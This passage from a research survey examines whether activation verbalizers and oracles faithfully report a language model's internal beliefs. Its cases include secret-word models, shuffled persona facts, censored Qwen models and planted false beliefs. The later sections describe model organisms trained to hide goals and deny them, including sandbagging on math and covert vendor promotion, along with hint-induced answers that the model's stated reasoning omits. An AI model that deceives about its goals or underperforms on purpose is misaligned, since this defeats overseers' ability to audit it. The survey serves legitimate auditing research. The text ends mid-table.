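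A weaker objection remains. Even with chat mixed in, these models were trained to use one word over and over, and the prompts that revealed it were about a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues warn that realistic training changes a model in many more ways, and their oracles did worse on the PersonaQA tests, which cover facts from invented biographies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case where nobody planted the secret. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the right language well before the reply and almost never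 mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

This is closer to what an auditor would face, but the comparison is less controlled. Anthropic's NLAs usually start from some version of the Claude model they describe, so this one may have learned the same habit of guessing a user's native language from faint clues in the text. A version of Opus trained without the faulty examples would provide a control. If the same NLA read that version's activations on the same five prompts and didn't mention Russian, the original mentions must have come from the model's state.

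## Whose beliefs does it report when model and verbalizer disagree?

When the target model and the verbalizer hold different beliefs about the same thing, a wrong answer that matches the verbalizer's belief can show that the answer came from the verbalizer. The secret-word models gave little opportunity for this, since a verbalizer has no strong belief about what a model's secret word is. Li and colleagues built a test around beliefs a verbalizer does hold, such as where people called Mohammad Aziz tend to come from.

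### Invented people with shuffled facts

Li and colleagues' dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 fictional people. Each has a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting 36,000 texts to make the target model. They gave this model the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and passed its activations to a verbalizer that hadn't been trained on the biographies. The verbalizer then had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x".

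The dataset has three versions, each with its own target model. In the plausible version, the facts suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. The shuffled version keeps the names but swaps the facts between people, so he comes from France, eats Argentine barbecue and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

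These are the scores for country of origin, where the text-only rows show an ordinary model that read the sentence and the question:

| | Plausible | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA method, Llama | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes, Llama | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Text-only Llama | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LatentQA method, Ministral | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Text-only Ministral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

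The Ministral rows show that a large lead over a text-only baseline can be weak evidence that a verbalizer reads the target's state. On the plausible version, the verbalizer got every country right. The baseline got almost none, mostly because it refused to answer or chatted past the twenty-token limit. When the facts were shuffled, the verbalizer's lead disappeared.

The zeros for the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned these facts fairly well, getting 86% of the country tokens right when completing sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from". But the verbalizer had never encountered the word "Veloria", so even if it detected something unusual in the activation, it would have had to spell an unknown name from a vector.

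The shuffled version doesn't have this problem, because "France" is as easy for the verbalizer to write as "Pakistan". Li and colleagues also scored the verbalizer on the shuffled target's activations again, this time counting the plausible facts as correct. The LatentQA verbalizer named the plausible country 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. It also favored the plausible answer for music (49% to 6%), board games (42% to 1%), sports (36% to 8%) and food (17% to 3%).

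The 94% is also higher than the 72% the verbalizer scored on the target that had actually learned the plausible countries. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is hard to reconcile with the verbalizer reading what its target learned.

Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was relying on its own knowledge of the world. They are probably right, but the target also learned in its original training that people called Mohammad Aziz often come from Pakistan, and fine-tuning may not have erased this. Its activations may have represented the name's usual origin as well as, or instead of, the country from the biographies. A verbalizer that answered "Pakistan" would then be reading something the target represents, though not the answer the target had learned to give. The shuffled facts can't separate these explanations, because both models started with the same associations. Separating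 them would require a verbalizer whose associations differ from its target's.

### Was the fact there to read?

The target might retrieve "France" only when a sentence requires a country, and "My name is Mohammad Aziz" doesn't. In that case, even a perfect verbalizer would find no country in the activations. Li and colleagues chose the sentence because it appeared in none of the compared methods' training data, which is fair to all of them but may have made the test too hard. Activations from the end of "Mohammad Aziz is from" would be a better choice. If the target is about to write "France", its late activations there must encode that answer in some form, while a verbalizer that recovered the name and guessed the country would still output "Pakistan".

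Li and colleagues trained a probe on 160 invented people from a related dataset and tested it on the remaining 40. Its accuracy averaged 25% across the six attributes, each of which had at most ten possible answers. This suggests that the target's activations represented the facts only weakly, although 160 examples are very few for a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers.

A verbalizer trained on the original model may also be unable to read a fine-tuned copy, though this does not seem to be a general problem for NLAs. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that NLAs reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned copies with little loss in all but the largest of their four models.

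### When the verbalizer knows something the target doesn't

Li and colleagues used the same 200 people to reverse the test. They taught a verbalizer about the fantasy world and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had never heard of it. A faithful reader should score zero here, because the target has no beliefs about these people. The table compares this with an earlier run in which the target knew the facts too:

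| Attribute | LatentQA, target knows | LatentQA, target doesn't | Patchscopes, target knows | Patchscopes, target doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The scores for the ignorant target range from 0.12 to 0.50 and are slightly higher on average than those for the target that knew the facts. There is no sign that the target's knowledge helped, but the comparison is rough because the ignorant-target run seems to have used people the verbalizer had learned about, while the other run used people it hadn't.

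With at most ten possible answers, a verbalizer that had learned the list and picked at random would be right at least 10% of the time, and more often if it favored the common answers. The 0.12 for country is therefore about what guessing would produce. The 0.45 for food is harder to explain by guessing, and may mean that the verbalizer recovered the name from the activation and supplied the food it had learned for that person.

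The guessing rate for Patchscopes is unknown because it gets 32 attempts per vector. If every attempt were an independent random pick from ten answers, at least one would be right 97% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{32}$). Its scores are far lower, so many attempts must have repeated each other or named no valid answer. Li and colleagues ran a good control for a similar problem in the shuffled data, where Patchscopes scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. They asked an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times, with no activations, and counted a success if any answer was right. It scored 0.19 on both, so Patchscopes was probably guessing most of the time. The same control with the fantasy-trained verbalizer would give the guessing rate for the reverse test.

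Whatever that rate is, an ordinary Llama has no information that the people of Lumina eat Braiseroast, so whenever the verbalizer produced such a word, it came from the verbalizer's own weights. The verbalizer may have memorized the particular person's dish or produced one from the list. Either would mislead an auditor, because the verbalizer presents the answer as a fact about the target.

A further experiment swapped the models more directly. The verbalizer read a list of names with descriptions, then had to describe a name supplied as an activation. An ordinary Llama was right 2% to 3% of the time when it read activations from the shuffled target, about the same as when it read them from another ordinary Llama. A verbalizer that had also learned the shuffled facts was right 19% to 35% of the time, depending on the layer.

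A verbalizer can also report a belief suggested by the person questioning it. In one case, the target had processed a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When Li and colleagues told the LatentQA verbalizer that they thought the currency was the forint but weren't sure, it corrected them and named the New Zealand dollar. When they said that it must be the shekel, the verbalizer agreed that it was "indeed the Shekel". Suggestions like these substantially lowered its average score on the fact-retrieval tasks. An auditor who suspects a particular answer should therefore avoid mentioning it in the question.

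### Activation oracles do somewhat better

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles. The original data were not public, so they built their own version with 100 people and 50,000 texts, and fine-tuned three open models on it. The oracles had trained only on the models as they were before this fine-tuning. The verbalizer named the right fact about 5% of the time with no oracle training and about 14% of the time with the full training mixture.

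Text inversion can't explain the rise directly, because the sentence contains only a name and the shuffling has broken the link between names and facts. But some of the rise could come from better guessing. An untrained model may not answer with a sport at all, while a trained oracle might reliably name a popular one. Many answers in this dataset apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of them would be right about 3% to 5% of the time, and a more common answer would be right more often. A good control would be to give the trained oracle the original model's activations for the same names and use its score as the guessing rate.

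Results on the yes-or-no version of the test are somewhat reassuring. The oracles judged statements such as "Maria Silva's favorite sport is hockey", with a balanced mix of true and false cases. The trained oracles clearly beat both Patchscopes and oracles trained only on the LatentQA data. For the Llama and Qwen families, they even beat the fine-tuned models, which answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the oracles may be able to use information that the fine-tuned models can't easily use in that format. They also think the fine-tuned models scored poorly because they never encoded the facts robustly, which would partly explain the oracles' low scores on open questions.

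Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle scored 35% on open questions, far more than the other oracles. The extra training tasks don't explain this, because the different training mixtures all scored about the same, within the margin of error. Anthropic's researchers also trained this oracle differently, for example by updating all of its weights, so it isn't clear why it scored higher.

An oracle can probably pick up a few facts that exist only in the target's weights, so verbalizers are not necessarily limited to facts in their own. But at 14% accuracy, about six in seven answers are wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty. It would be useful to know how many of the wrong answers match the person's original, unshuffled facts. If most do, an auditor would mainly be getting the oracle's own associations with names.

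### Facts that a model knows but won't state

In PersonaQA, the target and verbalizer have different knowledge, but with censored models they may have the same knowledge and still give different answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and have learned to suppress it.

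The researchers who ran the backtracking and pirate tests tried activation oracles on this problem. They asked the target about the persecution of Falun Gong practitioners, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, then asked the oracle whether the target was hiding information. The oracle always distinguished these topics from ordinary ones, but the prompt alone would be enough to do that. A normal copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and on the Falun Gong and Uyghur prompts it gave more detail about what the target was leaving out.

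The researchers also asked the oracle the questions without activations. It revealed the censored information more readily, and on Falun Gong and Tiananmen it sometimes did better than the oracle with activations. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already knew the facts. The researchers suspect that training it to answer questions about hidden information and system prompts made it censor itself less. Someone who saw only the runs with activations could easily have thought that the oracle was extracting suppressed knowledge from the target.

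If the oracle reveals less with activations than without them, the activations must still be affecting its answers. Perhaps they carry some of the target's tendency to withhold information, or perhaps a string of unfamiliar vectors makes the oracle less fluent. Three prompts are too few to tell. But the control does show that these answers can't be used as evidence about the target, since the oracle would have given them without the activations.

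Casademunt and Cywiński found that a censored model prompted to judge whether its own answers were false did nearly as well as an uncensored model. A verbalizer would have to outperform this simpler method to be worth using here.

A better test would use a fact that the target has learned but suppresses, and that the verbalizer never learned. Researchers could teach a model an invented scandal, train it to deny the scandal, and read its activations with a verbalizer that predates both steps.

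### An English prompt and a Russian reply

The language-switching problem in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 involves a belief nobody deliberately planted. In the Russian transcript, the NLA's explanations mentioned the language and also described the model as suspecting that the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. A human reading the same English prompt would have had little reason to suspect this, even after seeing the word "vodka".

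The champagne test and the faulty training examples are good evidence that the NLA did not invent "Russian". The examples also explain why such a state would exist, because a model could do well on them only by guessing the prompt's original language from faint clues.

It's less clear that the model believed anything about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analyzed their five transcripts by counting mentions of each language, but a model that was only preparing to write Russian would also produce mentions of Russian. The faulty examples could have taught the model to form a view of the user's background, or just to predict that a certain style of English precedes Russian text.

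Because NLAs often get details wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to put more trust in themes that recur across tokens than in specific statements. "Russian" is well supported by that standard, but the claim about the user's first language needs separate evidence. One could ask the model, in the same conversation, to guess where the user grew up, or give it a task in which the user's background matters but the language of the reply doesn't.

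All five transcripts also come from cases where the model switched languages. It would help to know how often the explanations mention a foreign language in similar conversations where the model replied in English. The explanations almost never mention other foreign languages, which suggests that false alarms are rare.

### False beliefs from invented documents

Researchers can plant a false belief much more thoroughly than PersonaQA does by training a model on thousands of documents from a world in which the belief is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.3-70B that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, among other false facts. They wrote a detailed description of the invented world, and a language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised the documents. They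 trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without the web pages it kept bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

This would suit a verbalizer test well. Suppose the target reads a recipe that gives no temperature, and a verbalizer trained on the original model reports what temperature the target has in mind. An answer of "450" must come from the target, since the recipe doesn't mention it and the verbalizer believes in 350. An answer of "350" is ambiguous, because it could be the verbalizer's own belief, or training may never have fully changed the target's belief to 450.

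Slocum and colleagues therefore tested how deeply the target held such beliefs. They had it write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, told it that its training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns. Most of the planted beliefs survived, but those that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

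Probes gave mixed results. A probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones generally classified the planted facts as true and the real ones as false. It did the same when a system prompt had merely argued for the false fact, even though the model abandoned those beliefs when challenged, so this kind of probe can't show on its own whether a model believes a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to detect planted falsehoods in a smaller model. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a falsehood, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

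Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that planting a belief doesn't avoid the problem of finding out what a model believes. Checking whether the training worked requires the same methods as testing any other model's beliefs. Beliefs can also change with the context. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, which they take as a real change of belief. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. A researcher testing a verbalizer should therefore check the target's belief in the same context that supplies the activations, because a belief the target states in one conversation may not be the one it holds in another.

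Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) comes close to this. It trains a model on invented documents to get it to output a particular marker, which visibly shows that the training changed the model's behavior. The documents are built around 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type.

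Verbalizers have been used on some models of this kind. The biased version of Claude Haiku 3.5 was one, but its NLA had inherited the target's knowledge. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They planted five false facts, including one about cakes and one about how Kansas voted on abortion, and compared each model's activations with the original's. They read the difference partly with Patchscopes. But an auditor can learn only the topic of the training from a trace that points to baking. The verbalizer would have to produce the false baking temperature to show that it had read the false belief.

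In the same paper, using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text made the trace of the training fainter, but it also lowered the model's score for believing the false fact. If a verbalizer then failed to report 450, that might be because the target no longer believed it.

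## What does it report when the text misleads?

Planting a false belief in a model takes a lot of training, but a conversation with an ordinary model can also mislead a reader. The model may give an answer for one reason while the text suggests another. If researchers can establish the real reason by other means, they can check whether a verbalizer reports it.

### A rigged calculator

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. In its system prompt, Opus was told that users could not see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately. Opus answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

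Someone who stopped reading at the tool's output would expect Opus to answer 492, while someone who read the whole transcript would probably conclude that Opus had misreported the result, by mistake or on purpose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a different account in the NLA's explanations, which suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that stored answer. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each of a model's learned features contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while Opus read the problem. When Opus wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on its own earlier result.

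The NLA was therefore probably right about something the transcript doesn't mention. But a good reader could have inferred nearly as much from the text alone. Doing the sum shows that 491 is correct, and the natural explanation for a correct answer that contradicts the tool is that the model did the sum itself. An NLA that recovered the problem from the activations could reason the same way. It would be harder to guess that Opus had its answer before the tool ran, rather than checking the sum afterward, and the attribution graph independently supports that timing.

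The explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that Opus noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. But the activation at that token can carry both 492 and 491, and a verbalizer that recovered both numbers might mention deception simply because a human reader would suspect it. The attribution graph doesn't show whether Opus noticed a conflict, because it traces only where the answer came from.

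To separate these possibilities, researchers need pairs of runs that look alike but happened for different reasons.

### Did the hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï used such pairs in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. He gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B multiple-choice questions with a hint in front, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The models had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning. He also ran each question without the hint to get the models' own answers.

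In one case the correct answer was A, but Qwen answered B when it had no hint. Two versions of the hint then gave these results:

| | Professor suggests | Qwen answers | Without the hint | True account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed prompt | D | D | B | The hint caused the answer |
| Control prompt | B | B | B | The answer is Qwen's own |

In both versions, the professor names a letter and the model gives that letter. Only the run without the hint distinguishes the two versions, and neither the NLA nor anyone judging its explanations has access to that run.

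The other hints were a block of metadata containing the answer, grading code that the model supposedly couldn't see, and a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each type of hint made Qwen choose the suggested wrong option 15 to 35 percentage points more often. The hints swayed Qwen on 194 prompts, each of which had a control.

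The labels are imperfect because the run without the hint shows that Qwen would have answered B anyway, but not that it ignored the professor. If Qwen obeyed the professor both times, one run would count as swayed and the other as Qwen's own answer, even though the same process produced both.

Even so, a linear probe on the activation just before the answer letter could partly distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Its AUC was 0.73 on MMLU and 0.72 on WMDP for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Denamganaï chose this position because the probe worked best there among the nine he tried with Qwen, which may slightly inflate Qwen's scores. He reused the position for Gemma without searching again, so the choice doesn't inflate Gemma's scores.

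The NLAs were given the same activations, but none of their 465 explanations for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The explanations described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer.

A language model that read the transcript could easily identify which of the four hints a prompt contained, but the NLAs' explanations gave almost no help. So these NLAs were not recovering the prompt and reporting the reading it suggests. At the token tested, they left out both the hint and its influence. They might mention the hint at other tokens, which Denamganaï did not test.

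### A shortcut for anyone who knows the answers

An explanation could still contain indirect clues, so Denamganaï also tested whether various readers could use it to choose between two accounts, one in which the hint caused the answer and one in which the answer was the model's own. He compared each reader's score with its score when given the explanation of a different prompt:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

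A gain of 0 means the right explanation was no more useful than a wrong one, and a gain of 1 means the right explanation led to a perfect score.

A reader who knows the correct answers can do well on this comparison without knowing anything about the model's state. Denamganaï chose the hint in every swayed prompt to point to a wrong option, while the hint in a control prompt points to the model's own answer, which is usually right. The reader can therefore attribute the model's answer to the hint whenever the hint points to a wrong option.

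On MMLU this shortcut alone gives an AUC of 0.82. It is right about every swayed prompt, so it must be right about roughly 64% of the controls to average 0.82 over two groups of equal size. The shuffled comparison doesn't remove the advantage, because a reader given the wrong explanation also loses the information about which question the model was answering.

A verbalizer could take the same shortcut. It might recover the question and the hint, use its own knowledge to infer that the hint is wrong, and report that the hint caused the answer. That report would often be correct, but only because of how the researcher chose the prompts.

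To rule out the shortcut, Denamganaï rescored the test on prompts where every hint pointed to a wrong option, keeping only the controls in which the model's own answer was also wrong. He gave swayed and control prompts equal weight. The shortcut now labels every prompt as swayed, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. In a stricter version, he used only questions the model got wrong without a hint, so that the two groups were also equally difficult. On the MMLU questions in this set, the probe still reached 0.84, but there were so few questions that the 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.96.

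After this correction, a language model that read Qwen's explanations gained nothing from them. Two simpler automatic readers gained at most 8%. A language model that read the transcript instead of the explanations gained 17% on the main corrected set, probably by judging how likely Qwen was to follow such a hint. For Gemma, reading the transcript gave a gain of only 4%.

An activation oracle for Gemma did no better than the NLA, but Denamganaï gave it only a single activation, from a layer it had not been trained on, and the prompt "Describe this text." A good answer to that prompt would describe the text. He leaves asking an oracle directly about the competing accounts to future work.

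### Questions with no right answer

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood avoided the shortcut by using opinion questions from international surveys. He ran each question with and without an influence, and counted the model as swayed if its answer changed to the suggested option. In one version, an invented person described themselves and stated a preference. In another, the prompt claimed that most people in a recent survey had chosen a certain option. He tested two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, on activations from the last token of the prompt.

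Sood trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the explanations instead of looking for explicit statements about influence. This makes the test more lenient, because the classifier can use any regular difference in wording, even one a human reader would miss.

The classifier could tell which answer the model was about to give almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98. It could also tell which option the influence favored (0.81 and 0.92 in the two cases where he could measure this). But it could hardly tell whether the influence had changed the answer:

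| Evidence about whether the influence changed the answer | Invented person | Claimed survey |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the NLA's explanation | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no more useful than the answer alone. For the claimed survey, they were slightly less useful than the text of the question, which scored 0.614 with Qwen. The activation contained much more, since a probe limited to one dimension of it still reached 0.765. For the invented person, the probe's lead was modest, so there may have been less to report.

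The NLAs predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written it, which counts in their favor. An NLA that recovered only the general topic from the activation couldn't have predicted the answer so reliably. These NLAs seem much better at reporting what the model is about to do than why it will do it.

Scores were far higher (0.829 to 0.920) on another dataset, in which a user states an opinion before asking about it. But that dataset contains only 32 distinct claims, compared with 200 survey questions, and the opinion swayed the models 47% of the time. The models also wrote out their reasoning, and the words in that reasoning predicted the outcome nearly as well as the explanations did. Sood thinks the scores are higher because the dataset is easier.

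He suspects that the NLAs leave out the effect of the influence because training never rewards them for including it. To test this, he added a sentence to each explanation stating, truly or falsely, that the user's opinion had moved the model, and had the reconstructor rebuild the activation. The true sentence helped no more than the false one, and both did worse than an unrelated sentence. This fits his suspicion, but the reconstructor may instead have been unable to use a blunt sentence unlike anything the verbalizer writes. The same fact described in the verbalizer's own style might have helped.

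Sood chose a word classifier because his language-model judge failed a basic check. He planted the same unusual word in every explanation of a swayed run and in none of the others, then asked the judge to pick the swayed run from each pair. The judge was right 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, where guessing gives 50%. So a judge that finds nothing in a verbalizer's text may have missed something. This problem matters less for the hint experiment, where the explanations never mentioned a hint.

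### An oracle that defaults to "No"

Unlike an NLA, which describes an activation without being given a question, an activation oracle can be asked directly what influenced the model's answer. The researchers who ran the backtracking and pirate tests tried this with Qwen3-32B. They used everyday moral dilemmas for which the model reliably answered A, but switched to B when the user expressed a preference for B. Its written reasoning then argued for B and never mentioned the user's preference, so anyone who read only the reasoning would think B was the model's honest view.

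They gave the oracle activations from various points and asked questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" At most points, its answers barely distinguished the swayed runs from the others. With activations from the model's entire response, its AUC was 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but they scored it on its training examples, so it may have partly memorized them. The swayed runs all ended in B and the others in A, so the probe could also have learned to recognize an argument for B.

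The test used only ten prompts with the user's preference and ten without. If each prompt contributed one case, the 95% interval around 0.60 is about 0.35 to 0.85 by a standard approximation, which is compatible with both guessing and a fairly good oracle.

Bauer and colleagues replied that poor results like these largely reflect poor calibration. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 30% for every swayed run and 10% for every other run. It will always answer "No" and be right half the time, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On a related task built from the same collection of dilemmas, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

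The reply doesn't quite fit the original result, which was already an AUC. A default to "No" lowers an AUC only if researchers compute it from the yes-or-no answers rather than the probabilities, and it is unclear from the original account which they used. The small sample explains the difference between 0.60 and 0.83 at least as well.

The 0.83 result also doesn't show that the oracle read the model's reasons. An oracle could infer that the user's preference influenced the answer by recovering that preference from the activations and checking whether the answer matched it, and any reader of the full conversation could make the same inference. To rule this out, the test would need controls like Denamganaï's, in which the user prefers the answer that the model would have given anyway.

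Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks. These oracles usually matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. So when an oracle misses something a probe can find, the oracle may only need better training.

### The same denial, true in one model and false in another

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested an oracle where the text contains almost no evidence either way. They used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The UK AI Security Institute trained seven of them. One of these invents citations, for example, and another gives wrong answers to math questions in English but not in Spanish. The eighth steers business customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider.

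The researchers asked each model about its own goal and the other models' goals. Each model denied having any of them, so it lied about its own goal and told the truth about the rest. The researchers kept only the lies for which the model's private reasoning stated the goal, then removed that reasoning from the conversation. They appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the answer "Yes." and recorded the activations.

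The oracle, an early version from the research group Transluce, had trained on the original Qwen and so had never learned the secrets. It read every layer at every position and had to choose whether the assistant had responded truthfully. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe for each model on a large collection of other falsehoods. The last two columns give the share of lies that each method caught when it wrongly flagged no more than 2% of honest denials:

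| What the model hides | Oracle's AUC | Probe's AUC | Lies caught by oracle | Lies caught by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes animal welfare | 0.96 | 0.94 | 42% | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 13% | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 31% | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.93 | 0.90 | 44% | 17% |
| Underperforms at math | 0.80 | 0.63 | 6% | 5% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% | 48% |
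| Assumes the user is a man | 0.98 | 0.83 | 88% | 25% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% | 94% |

The oracle scored at least 0.80 on all eight models, which is good evidence that it picked up something about them that is not in the text. With so many activations, it could probably have recovered the whole conversation, but that would not have helped it much. If it had simply rated denials about certain topics as more suspicious than others, it would have scored well on models with a suspicious-sounding goal and badly on the rest, for an average near 0.5.

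The oracle's median AUC was 0.94 and the probe's was 0.91, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The probe read only six layers and the end of the conversation, and it is a much simpler model. The oracle, however, had to read activations from fine-tuned models that differed slightly from those it had trained on.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a method that takes less compute. They measured the probability each model gave to "No" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. This had a median AUC of 0.91, so the oracle added little to what the model's own probabilities already revealed. The appended question may have helped all three methods by leading the model to evaluate whether its answer was truthful.

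The oracle's verdicts were much worse than its AUC suggests. On five of the eight models, it generally put the probability that the assistant had been untruthful below 50%, even for lies. An auditor who read only its answers would have been told that most of those lies were truthful. The oracle's probabilities contained information about lying that its answers left out, which is the problem Bauer and colleagues describe.

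Both methods did worst on the model that underperforms at math, perhaps because it did not clearly regard the goal as its own. In its private reasoning, it tends to describe what it was trained to do, not what it does. When the conversation already included an example of the model getting a math question wrong, the probe's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The low scores may therefore mean that the model held the target belief only weakly, not that the methods failed to read it.

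The Bird Labs model provides a further control because it pursues its goal only when the system prompt identifies a business customer, and otherwise behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers, which were lies, but only 2% of the same kind of denial to free users. The two system prompts differed in a single line, which does not mention Bird Labs.

### How often does the information fail to reach the text?

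In these tests, the verbalizers most often left out information when they weren't asked about it. The hint was missing from all 1,095 NLA explanations, although probes could partly detect its effect in the same activations. When Hollinsworth and colleagues asked an oracle directly about truthfulness, it caught 61% of lies (1,494 of 2,442) at the strict threshold, compared with 39% for the probe. But almost half of those lies came from the two models that make assumptions about gender, and the oracle did especially well on them. For the median model, the oracle caught 43% and the probe 40%.

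Asking a direct question may not be the main reason for this difference, because the oracle also had the activations from a whole conversation, while each NLA had only one activation. One test would be to give an oracle all the activations from Denamganaï's hint runs and ask whether the hint changed the answer, then ask again with a single activation.

An NLA's explanation can include things nobody thought to ask about, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. But a hint may have had an effect even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

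## Does it report thoughts the model never writes down?

In the hint experiment, NLAs left out something that influenced the model's answer. An auditor would also want to know about thoughts the model doesn't write down, such as the steps behind a sum it answers immediately or a suspicion that the conversation is a test. Reports of these thoughts are hard to check because the transcript has no statement to compare them with, though it may still contain enough clues for a reader to guess them.

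### Sums without working

The researchers who steered a model toward pirates also gave Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. Before the model answered, they asked an activation oracle what the answer would be. They gave the oracle activations from either the whole prompt or only the formatting tokens that open the model's turn. The oracle answered "10" and "12" for every problem, including ones whose correct answers were 138 and −8369.

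This result doesn't look like successful text inversion either, since a verbalizer that had recovered the problem from the whole prompt could at least have attempted the sum. The researchers caution that they didn't carefully check the oracle's other candidates, and the right number may have ranked high among them. The activations also came from halfway through the model, which may not have computed the answer by that point.

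Even if the oracle had been right every time, that would have told us little, because a verbalizer that recovers an arithmetic problem can solve it itself. It can also write out the steps, whereas the target model had to answer immediately. An arithmetic problem has the same answer whichever model is being read, unlike the prompt in the experiment with three hidden words, which called for three different answers depending on the model. An unwritten intermediate result is therefore a fair test only if a reader couldn't compute it from the prompt alone.

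Researchers could hide one of the numbers by training the target on invented documents in which Alice is 34, then asking it to double her age and add 5. A verbalizer that had never seen the documents could report the intermediate result, 68, only by getting it from the activations. Problems that the target gets wrong are also useful, because any working that led to its wrong answer would differ from a competent reader's.

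### Competition problems answered at once

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), whose work *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* cites as an example of reading a single position, looked for unspoken reasoning in NLA explanations. They gave three models about 900 competition problems for school students and had them answer immediately. The NLA for each model read one activation, from the last token before the answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded what it wrote. The explanations for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, were almost useless. The table shows the results for the other two on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right and 78 wrong:

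| The explanation | Gemma right | Gemma wrong | Llama right | Llama wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
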